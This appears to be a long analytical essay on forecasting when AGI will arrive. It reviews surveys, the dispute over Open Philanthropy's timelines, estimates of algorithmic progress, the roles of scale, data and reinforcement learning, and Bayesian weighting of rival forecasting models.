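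Heads of AI companies were saying nearly the opposite. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei's remark that AGI could come as early as 2026 alongside the survey, and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But LeCun, then still at Meta, said that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

By then forecasters had become fairly good at predicting test scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

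Forecasters were less accurate about longer tasks in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to do with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. While the survey was still open, a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Planned Obsolescence's January forecast of task length also looked clearly too low by early March, according to its *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

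The panel's dates for AGI were still late. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. For a single forecaster, this would mean about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median of 2047, so they no longer lagged behind the experts. The demanding definition required AI to beat 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. These dates, like those from surveys before 2020, don't show how much weight anyone gave to scaling.

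### The dispute about Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky offered another explanation. He charged that Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement it belonged to, had promoted late dates for AI and low estimates of its danger, and that the foundation had let these beliefs control its grants. His main example of a late date was Cotra's 2050 median. He said staff had told him that her report represented the foundation's view and that grant applicants should address it. He thought such an institution wants to look daring without holding opinions extreme enough to embarrass it. The foundation had also held a contest inviting people to change its mind about AI, and he said it gave all the prizes to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk.

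Several people who had worked on the foundation's reports or knew its staff disagreed. One thought that many staff had expected AI within 30 years, and that most of the money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at early and dangerous scenarios. Another said that Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, had existed as a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, so the foundation had taken such dates seriously before ChatGPT came out. A researcher who had run an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 reported eight participants' median dates for AGI. They ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a midpoint of 2034, which does not fit well with the claim that Oxford's effective altruists expected AI late.

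The superforecasters expected far less spending on training runs than Cotra had two years earlier. This is the best evidence that the charge does not explain mainstream opinion, because forecasts shaped by the foundation's influence should have been much closer to hers. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation might have signaled that it welcomed only disagreement that favored later dates. That is possible, but he offered the contest as a parallel and had no direct evidence about the tournament. Such a signal also would not explain why the NLP researchers were so doubtful.

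Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's date but also gave scaling little weight. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that he guessed scaling it up would not produce AGI. He had long expected AI to come early, but for reasons other than scaling.

His charge may still be partly right about Open Philanthropy. He asked whether anyone who expected earlier dates really controlled money or publicity, and most answers were recollections from people with ties to the foundation. Private beliefs also mattered less to outsiders than the published report, which had a median of 2050.

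### Which explanations fit

Secrecy does little to explain why mainstream forecasts gave scaling little weight after 2020. By 2022 anyone could read OpenAI's scaling papers and Cotra's report, and NLP researchers thought belief in scaling was almost three times as common as it was. If believers had still been hiding their views, their colleagues would probably have underestimated how common the belief was. Secrecy may have mattered more in 2017 and 2018, but nobody asked researchers then how common they thought the belief was.

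The surveys' design can't be the main reason either, since most people said they doubted scaling when asked directly. But it did hide those doubts from readers of the earlier surveys.

Researchers' career incentives probably explain less of the scepticism about scaling than critics of academia suppose. In the NLP survey, whether respondents worked in industry or at a university correlated only weakly with their answers. The strongest correlation was −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that private firms have too much influence, and the correlation with views on scaling was no stronger than about 0.19. The comparison is imperfect because many of the industry researchers also had to publish. But superforecasters, who gain nothing from inventing new methods, were more sceptical than the experts in 2022. They may have absorbed the doubts of the researchers they read.

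The influence of past hardware failures is harder to assess because no survey asked about them. They could explain why the forecasters were pessimistic about AI and optimistic about hydrogen, but so could any other reason for doubting AI in particular.

The missing exchange rate and the expectation that scale would stop helping remain as explanations. Both fit the later record, in which forecasters learned to predict test scores a year ahead while experts' dates for AGI stayed near the middle of the century. The first should produce a wide distribution for R, and the second should put a lot of probability on "never." About half of the NLP survey's respondents seem to have had a specific missing ingredient in mind. For the others, disagreeing with scaling could mean giving it a 45 percent chance or a 1 percent chance, and none of these surveys recorded which.

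## Whether scale or new ideas drove progress after 2020

Many of the language researchers who doubted scaling in 2022 thought that models lacked some particular ingredient. Models have improved enormously since then, but this alone doesn't prove the doubters wrong, because developers also changed their methods as they spent more on compute. The breakthrough assumption is wrong only if the progress needed no new idea comparable to the transformer. The cleanest test would be to train a model with GPT-3's design on the same kind of text, using a thousand times more compute. Nobody has published such a test, so researchers have had to use statistics and small experiments to separate the effects of compute and better methods.

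### Estimating algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. For each model they recorded the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and how well it predicted the text. Then they fitted a formula of this kind:

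loss = A / (effective N)^α + B / (effective D)^β

Effective N and effective D are the actual N and D multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model with the same N and D, the formula attributes the difference to better methods.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a loss that took 10²² FLOP in 2020 would have taken an eighth of that in 2022. Between 2014 and 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The researchers attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in prediction to the growth in compute and the rest to better algorithms.

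The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ by nearly that much. The method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Developers with more compute probably had better methods too, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this problem, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

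Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, also wrote that 2026 article, and he now trusts the study's estimate less. The central estimates he collected range from threefold to twentyfold a year. Some comparisons give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240-millionfold in a year. Ho's own guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His guess includes improvements made after pretraining (the initial training on text).

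If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho points out that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Two other explanations are that some inventions save more compute in larger models and that the training data got better.

### Savings that grow with compute

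In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the savings. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested still left the total below a factor of 100.

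They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is further from zero, so its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. The table applies both formulas.

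| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90 times |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10²² | 540 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 times |

Using the saving measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP as a fixed multiplier would give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 200 at 10²² FLOP. The error also affects growth rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept training the same modern transformer on more compute each year and invented nothing, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

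At the compute used for a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate a 3,360-fold saving in compute over LSTMs. Switching to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6.

In the arrival equation, slower growth in compute C(t) would therefore also slow the measured growth in efficiency A(t). R is the requirement with the methods of 2020, which already included transformers, so a forecaster shouldn't count the factor of 352 again. The remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to a little under ten by 2023. If efficiency had tripled every year, the gain over those three years would have been 27.

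These results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude from final experiments that Gundlach's team ran in three days on eight graphics chips. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can reduce the total saving from 3,360 to 485 or raise it to about 36,000. The researchers also used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage, since LSTMs fall behind mainly on long passages. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than any of the totals.

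### Smaller models and more text

The factor of 3.7 comes from a correction to OpenAI's scaling laws. Kaplan's group had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that model size and data should grow about equally, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens to demonstrate it. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to details such as using small test models and leaving some parameters out of the count.

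DeepMind's formula, which Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, shows what GPT-3 had lacked:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the size term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.25. The shortage of text therefore added about four times as much to the predicted loss as the shortage of parameters. By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens would have matched GPT-3 with a third of the compute. Meta's LLaMA-13B, a model of about that size released in 2023, beat GPT-3 on most tests.

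Ho and colleagues likewise estimated that Chinchilla's method reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four. The method took careful measurement to find, but it was a better way to scale an existing design. It made very little difference at the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, so nobody could have learned much about it from small models.

### Better data

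Some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objected to the name for this reason. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested the idea by training every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public collections of text, all dating from 2019 to 2025. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that at 10¹⁹ FLOP the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

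This experiment was also small, and the comparison may favour data. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also note that many of the newer methods keep huge training runs from breaking down. A compute multiplier can't measure a method's contribution to a run that would have failed without it. Pretraining after 2020 therefore needed a lot of ingenuity, but most of it went into supplying larger networks with data and keeping their training stable.

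### What developers added to pretraining

Most of the additions that changed how models behave came after pretraining. The earliest was instruction tuning with human feedback. People write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare answers it has produced. A second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the model is trained further to produce answers that this network rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The idea dates from 2017, and applying it took very little compute. It mostly made existing knowledge easier to use, so it does not look like a missing component of intelligence, and it supports the complaint that prompting had understated what GPT-3 knew.

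Chain-of-thought reasoning was an even smaller invention. In 2022 researchers at Google put worked solutions into the prompt instead of bare answers, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 18 to 57 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. The method depended on scale and didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

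Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks turned the trick into a training method. The model gets a math or programming problem and may write thousands of steps before offering a solution. A program grades the solution, and if the grade is good, training makes all of those steps more likely. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel's November 2025 interview, Sutskever pointed out that with the basic version of this method, the model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so the method needs a network that is already fairly capable. Epoch AI similarly says that training GPT-2 this way would probably have been a waste of time.

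Reinforcement learning was an established method that DeepMind had used for Go, but applying it to long chains of reasoning in a pretrained language model was new. It also gave developers something else to scale. OpenAI used roughly ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in its model o3 as in o1, which introduced the approach in September 2024.

With o1, OpenAI also began to sell test-time compute. The longer the model reasons before answering, the better it tends to do on hard problems. The arrival equation omits this because C(t) includes only training compute. Test-time compute is clearly something developers can scale, but they pay for it with every answer, whereas they pay for training once.

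Ho and a colleague estimated that the early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. Ho and colleagues had put the transformer's contribution at about 7 times, with an interval from 3 to 46, which would make reasoning as large an advance as the transformer. Gundlach's estimate for the transformer was 352 times, which would make reasoning a much smaller one. The comparison is rough because the reasoning estimate is based on test scores and the transformer estimates are based on loss, but the claim that nothing comparable to the transformer has appeared since 2017 depends on the larger estimate.

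The same uncertainty affects Alexander's dispute with his critics over test-time compute. On Astral Codex Ten, he counts test-time compute as one of only two kinks in the history of AI trends, along with the faster growth of training runs from about 2010, but he considers it small for a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude. One critic answered that GPT-5 had used perhaps two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

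Alexander seems right about the size of the effect. At his figure of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, a tenfold gain moves the forecast date by about one year. But his critics are right that a forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected much less from GPT-5.

### Whether the recipe will keep working

By late 2025, even people who had bet their careers on scaling disagreed about what to do next. In *Dario Amodei*, Patel's February 2026 interview, Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that it was scaling just as pretraining had. He said that other companies had shown scores on mathematics contests rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on many other tasks. That evidence is mostly private, and a logarithmic curve means that each further gain of the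 same size requires multiplying training time by the same factor, such as ten.

Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalise as its tasks became more varied. He recalled that GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 generalised much better after training on a wide sample of the web. Reinforcement learning had started with mathematics contests and was expanding to programming and then to other work. He was 90 percent confident that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His remaining doubt was mostly about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

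Sutskever had told Patel almost the opposite three months earlier. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research "just with big computers". He said pretraining would run out of data, and he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100.

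This was a change for Sutskever, who had said in 2019 that compute and data would do amazing things. He later clarified, according to The Decoder, that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing. He also had an interest in the answer, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and needed ideas to matter more than the biggest computers. Amodei's company was spending heavily on the bet that scale mattered more.

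Sutton made the most specific case for a missing idea. In August 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a good and a bad example of his bitter lesson. They used enormous amounts of computation, but they depended on a finite supply of text that people had written. He also dismissed synthetic data (text or practice problems that programs generate) because he thought any simulated world is far simpler than the real one.

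Sutton's larger objection was that a language model's parameters stop changing once it is in use. If a developer updates them after each new example, the network tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed, his co-founder at a new company, described this as a flaw in the algorithms that more data and compute won't fix. They propose giving every parameter its own learning speed and regularly adding new random units to the network. They have not yet shown that this works at the size of a modern language model.

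In-context learning is the main reply to Sutton. Amodei argued that a model can learn a great deal from a prompt of a million tokens without changing its parameters. He admitted that pretraining takes trillions of words, far more than a person needs, but thought this might not matter because pretraining partly serves the role that evolution served for people. Patel, however, shared Sutton's doubts about special practice environments in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), he wrote that it wasn't clear models had become much better at learning from little data, since most of the improvement seemed to come from broader and better data.

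Patel's doubts are about how models learn, and they are compatible with very rapid progress in what models can do. If developers can buy or generate enough practice for every valuable task, models that learn inefficiently may still transform the economy. A forecaster then has to judge whether this inefficiency makes R infinite or only large.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

The clearest recent evidence of how far the combined methods can go comes from mathematics. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but had not proved the hypothesis. By October, AI had proved a weaker version of it and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann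 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

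The proof refutes the expectation that language models would stay weak at abstract reasoning. It is much less informative about scale alone, because the model had gone through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a mathematician was directing it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

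The timing doesn't settle the question either. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, or by only about half in three months, so this trend can't explain the step from partial progress in August to a full proof in November. Anthropic may have used a better model, used more compute for the search, or benefited from Alpöge's choice of direction.

Mathematics is also the subject where reinforcement learning should work best, because a program can check the answer. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. That would cover much valuable work, but it leaves open how well the skill transfers to tasks without a reliable test, which is where Amodei still had doubts.

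### The strong and the weak hypothesis since 2020

The strong scaling hypothesis looks much more plausible than it did in 2020. The leading models are still large neural networks descended from the transformer, and nobody had to build separate modules for arithmetic, grammar or common sense. How well the evidence supports the hypothesis depends on how strictly one reads it. Read strictly, it says that next-word prediction on ever more text is enough. Developers stopped testing that claim when they added reinforcement learning, and the value of that addition counts somewhat against it. A looser reading is that one network will become general when trained hard enough on sufficiently varied tasks. The record since 2020 supports this reading well, since it treats the graded problems used in reinforcement learning as more tasks.

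The broad reading, like Amodei's list of factors, is easier to defend partly because it rules out fewer outcomes. It would still be wrong if models kept improving on graded tasks without getting better at anything else, or if no amount of training let them learn a new job over several months.

The weak hypothesis was right that progress would require further inventions as well as compute, and especially right that those inventions would work well only in large models. Its more specific claim, that people would have to invent a component for each major function of the brain, has held up badly. Training on long problems has improved planning and self-correction without a planning module. Continual learning is the best remaining candidate for a missing component.

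The pure breakthrough assumption has done worse than either, because it implies that the timing of new ideas does not depend on compute. Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning on reasoning both became useful within a few years of GPT-3, once networks were large enough to benefit. Someone could have proposed either technique in 2010, but an experiment on the models of the time would probably have failed. If continual learning follows the same pattern, more compute will help researchers find it. But if Sutton is right that it needs a different learning algorithm from the start, researchers may learn very little from the largest language models about when it will arrive.

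## How to give an untested hypothesis a place in the model

A forecaster can include the scaling hypothesis in a forecast without first deciding whether it is true. She can write down one model in which AGI arrives once someone has a necessary new idea and another in which it arrives once there is enough compute, and give each a probability. The example below does this from the viewpoint of 2020. Its figures were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of when AGI will arrive.

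### Two models and a weight

In the ideas model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody makes the missing discovery, and AGI follows at once. The chance of AGI by 2035 is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 percent.

In the scaling model, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement R. The forecaster doesn't know R, so she gives its base-10 logarithm a bell curve with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3. This puts about two-thirds of the probability between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP. Effective compute starts at 10^23.5 FLOP in 2020, about the size of GPT-3's training run, and she rules out any lower value of R because AGI had not arrived by then. Effective compute grows either 2.4-fold a year, as Cotra's inputs implied, or 10.7-fold, as the later data suggest. By 2035 it reaches 10^29.2 FLOP at the slower rate, which gives a 27 percent chance of AGI by that year, or 10^38.9 at the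 faster rate, which gives over 99 percent.

If w is the weight on the scaling model, the forecast is

P(AGI by 2035) = (1 − w) × P(ideas model) + w × P(scaling model)

Someone who doubts scaling might set w at 5 percent. With slow growth, her forecast is about 15 percent, hardly different from the forecast of the ideas model alone.

### Why a wider range is no substitute

She could instead keep only the ideas model and admit more doubt about the 1 percent yearly chance. If she considers yearly chances of 0.2, 1 and 5 percent equally likely, her forecast for 2035 rises to 24 percent. That forecast stays the same whether compute grows quickly, slowly or not at all, even though the wider range looks like a generous allowance for surprises.

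Her forecast also moves in the wrong direction over time. In 2020 she gives AGI a 17 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Five years without AGI make the higher yearly chances less plausible, so her ten-year figure falls to 16 percent in 2025. In the scaling model, even with slow growth, the figure rises from 10 to 25 percent over the same period, because effective compute has grown eightyfold and is approaching the more likely values of R. No range of constant yearly chances can produce that rise.

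A model built around a trend can have the same problem. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, came with a simulation that forecast when AI would program better than the best people. It extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and sampled many of its inputs from ranges. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined one of the simulation's curves, to which the forecasters gave about 40 percent of the probability. Each doubling of task length took 10 percent less time than the one before, so with the central inputs the curve reached infinity in under four years from any starting length. When a reader cut the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still 2026, though its median was 2035.

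The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit the same record, given plausible excuses for ignoring some points. On these curves, superhuman programming arrives anywhere from within a year to never. titotal endorsed none of them. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several corrections but still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility. Sampling the inputs more widely could not settle that dispute, because the six curves use different equations.

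### How one result changes the weight

The forecaster now sees something like GPT-3. She uses Bayes's rule to multiply the odds on the scaling model by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under that model than under the other. If she judges it ten times more probable, her odds go from 5:95 to 50:95, and the weight on scaling rises from 5 to 34 percent. The table shows her illustrative forecast for 2035 before and after this change, at both growth rates.

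| Weight on the scaling model | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14.6% | 18.3% |
| 34 percent | 18.5% | 43.5% |

Raising the scaling model's weight from 5 to 34 percent adds about four percentage points to the overall forecast of AGI, and so does assuming faster growth alone. Making both changes adds 29 points. Growth matters only inside the scaling model, where switching from slow to fast growth raises the chance of AGI by 73 points. That switch raises the overall forecast by less than four points when the model has a weight of 5 percent, and by 25 points when it has a weight of 34 percent.

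Many people test a forecast by changing one input, putting it back and changing the next. Here they would see the two forecasts of about 18 percent but never the 43.5, and would conclude that neither input deserved much research. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call it an interaction when changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. They compare the possible inputs to a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the faces but never the corners. With ten inputs, all the points reached this way lie inside a sphere that fills a quarter of one percent of the cube. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a small medical example, in which the probability of a disease climbs steeply when the chances of two positive tests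 rise together.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers still vary one input at a time because it makes the cause of any change clear, and because varying everything at once may give an inconveniently wide range of results. They recommend varying the inputs together, then calculating how much of the variance each one explains. If the four forecasts in the table are equally likely, the weight explains 40 percent of the variance, growth explains 39 percent, and the interaction between them explains the rest.

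Davidson's 2021 report on waiting times shows the same effect in a real forecast. It averaged several rival models, one of which resembled the scaling model. That model spread 80 percent of its probability for R evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude between running a brain for two weeks and repeating evolution, and put the other 20 percent on higher values. It gave a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 29 percent if it cost $100 billion. But the model had a quarter of the weight in Davidson's compute estimate, which had a third of the weight in his simplest overall average. Through this model, a thousandfold difference in spending therefore changed that average by only about one percentage point.

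After setting the initial weights by intuition, Davidson also updated them by Bayes's rule. His only observation was that AGI had not arrived by 2020, which most reduced the weight of the models that predicted it soonest. If he had also included evidence such as what GPT-3 could do, the same method could have moved weight towards the models based on compute.

### Hobbhahn's criticism of fixed inputs

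Cotra had already given scaling most of the weight, so her growth rates affected her forecast much more than they would a sceptic's. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn called her model overconfident because it used single values for how quickly compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He wanted distributions that could change over time.

Hobbhahn's best-guess version halved the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, instead of every 2 to 3.5, and cut the weights of the evolution and genome anchors from 10 percent each to 3 percent and 1 percent, respectively. He also thought Cotra had been too quick to dismiss requirements close to what developers could already afford. This version gave a median of 2036. Partly because it still used fixed growth rates, which understated the uncertainty, he also gave a more spread-out personal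 forecast with a median of about 2041. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier. He had also withdrawn his one argument for a later date, that hardware progress was slowing, because it relied on a number format that AI developers had largely stopped using.

In the illustrative example, making slow and fast growth equally likely raises the scaling model's chance of AGI by 2035 from 27 to 63 percent. Someone who gives the scaling hypothesis a 5 percent chance would raise her overall forecast by only two points, but for Cotra the change could have been large. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified the growth rates as crucial. That depends on how wide the distributions would have been. Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years correspond to efficiency gains of 22 to 41 percent a year, and the later estimate was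 200 percent. A distribution confined to that range would have missed the later estimate, and so would one that stopped at the image study's 70 percent a year.

### Choosing the likelihood ratio

The ratio of ten in the example is a judgement about GPT-3, and reasonable people could have chosen 3 or 30 instead. With a ratio of 3, the weight on scaling rises to only 14 percent, and the forecast with fast growth is 26 percent. With a ratio of 30, the weight rises to 61 percent, and the forecast is 66 percent.

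One difficulty is that the ideas model doesn't specify how well a text predictor should add numbers. Statisticians argued about the general problem in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage replied that the list can always end with "something else", though he admitted that the probability of the data under that heading would be vague. Barnard asked how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. That probability is unknown, so nobody can calculate how much a head should count for or against "something else".

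### A remainder needs a direction

A forecaster who reserves some probability for "none of the above" also has to decide what it implies about the date. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for an event X and an argument A that may be unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A unsound) × P(A unsound)

If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe that experts consider nearly impossible at one in a billion, almost any flaw in the report means the true risk is higher. A flaw in a 15 percent forecast of AGI by 2035 could mean the true probability is higher or lower. Suppose the forecaster reserves 20 percent for models she hasn't thought of. If AGI could not arrive by 2035 under any of them, her forecast falls to about 12 percent. If it would arrive by then half the time, her forecast rises to 22 percent.

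People tend to assume that unknown factors will delay AI. Cotra assigned 10 percent to "none of these", but this covered only requirements above all her anchors, with no matching allowance for a shortcut. Hobbhahn likewise wrote that the considerations missing from his model, including unknown unknowns and wars, lengthened his timelines, and he later moved to an earlier date. A forecaster can divide the probability she reserves for unknowns between early and late surprises, and state the split.

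A forecaster can also attach a forecast to the probability she leaves for models not on her list. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022) describes a deliberately spread-out fallback forecast that gains weight when all the listed models predict badly, and treats a high weight on it as a sign that the models are collectively failing. Paid forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent on a test of competition mathematics, and the result was 50.3 percent. If a forecaster's listed models had given such a high score a 1 percent chance, and a fallback with 5 percent of the weight had given it a 50 percent chance, the fallback's weight would have risen to 72 percent. She would have known that something was missing from her list, but not what it was or how much sooner to expect AGI.

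Adding models one at a time never guarantees a complete list. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) notes that weighting models by their probabilities is optimal only if the candidates cover the whole process and the initial weights are right. The two models here leave out the weak scaling hypothesis, under which compute speeds up the search for ideas. A third model could start with a 1 percent yearly chance of the discovery and add half a percentage point for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The chance of the discovery by 2035 would then be 30 percent if compute grows slowly and 51 percent if it grows fast. Rayhawk and colleagues kept the structure of their own model fixed, but they warned in 2009 that policymakers neglect the "everything else" category.

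### Whether averaging guesses achieves anything

The forecaster in this example averages two rival models because she doesn't know which is right, and she should expect one of them to lose most of its weight as evidence comes in. Cotra's critics objected that averaging guesses with no connection to reality doesn't produce knowledge. They are right, and their objection applies here if the forecaster treats the 15 percent as a measurement whose errors have cancelled out.

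Including a bad model also does less harm than leaving out a good one. At a weight of 5 percent, a worthless scaling model can distort the forecast by at most five percentage points. If the forecaster leaves a model out, its weight is zero, and multiplying by a likelihood ratio can't raise it. She would have to notice the omission and rebuild the forecast, probably after the results had already surprised her.

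This defence works only for models that predict something before AGI arrives. Cotra tested the low end of her lifetime anchor this way when she argued that, if so little compute were enough, some company would already be making a lot of money from a weaker version of AGI. An anchor that nobody can test like this keeps roughly the weight the forecaster first gave it, and the critics are right that including it in the average adds no knowledge.

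### Evidence that could have come earlier

GPT-2 appeared fifteen months before GPT-3, and its larger versions generally did better at tasks they had not been trained for. A forecaster who thought this improvement twice as likely under the scaling model would have raised that model's weight from 5 to about 10 percent in early 2019. She could not then apply the full ratio of ten to GPT-3, because part of its success was no longer a surprise. If she thought GPT-3's success five times as likely under scaling, given GPT-2's results, she would end up at the same 34 percent.

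The most useful observations come from training the same design at several sizes and testing it on tasks it was not trained for. If a hundredfold increase in compute had lowered the loss but brought no new abilities, the forecaster should have reduced the weight she gave to scaling. To keep hindsight out of the likelihood ratio, she needs to write down what each model implies before the results are out, including what would count against it.

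Growth in effective compute has to be estimated separately, since a larger budget for training runs is little evidence of whether scaling works. After two years, effective compute would be about 6 times higher at the slow rate and 114 times higher at the fast one. Even poor measurements of algorithmic progress would show that difference, as long as someone makes them on current language models.

Fast growth also makes the scaling model easier to refute. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the model gives about a one-in-three chance that AGI would have arrived by 2026. The absence of AGI, taken alone, would reduce the weight on scaling from 34 to 27 percent, although models have also gained many abilities since 2020 that count in favour of scaling. Continual learning can now provide a similar test. Before the next much larger model comes out, a forecaster can record her probability that it will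 learn an unfamiliar job over several months if scaling is enough, and her probability that it will do so if a new algorithm is still needed.
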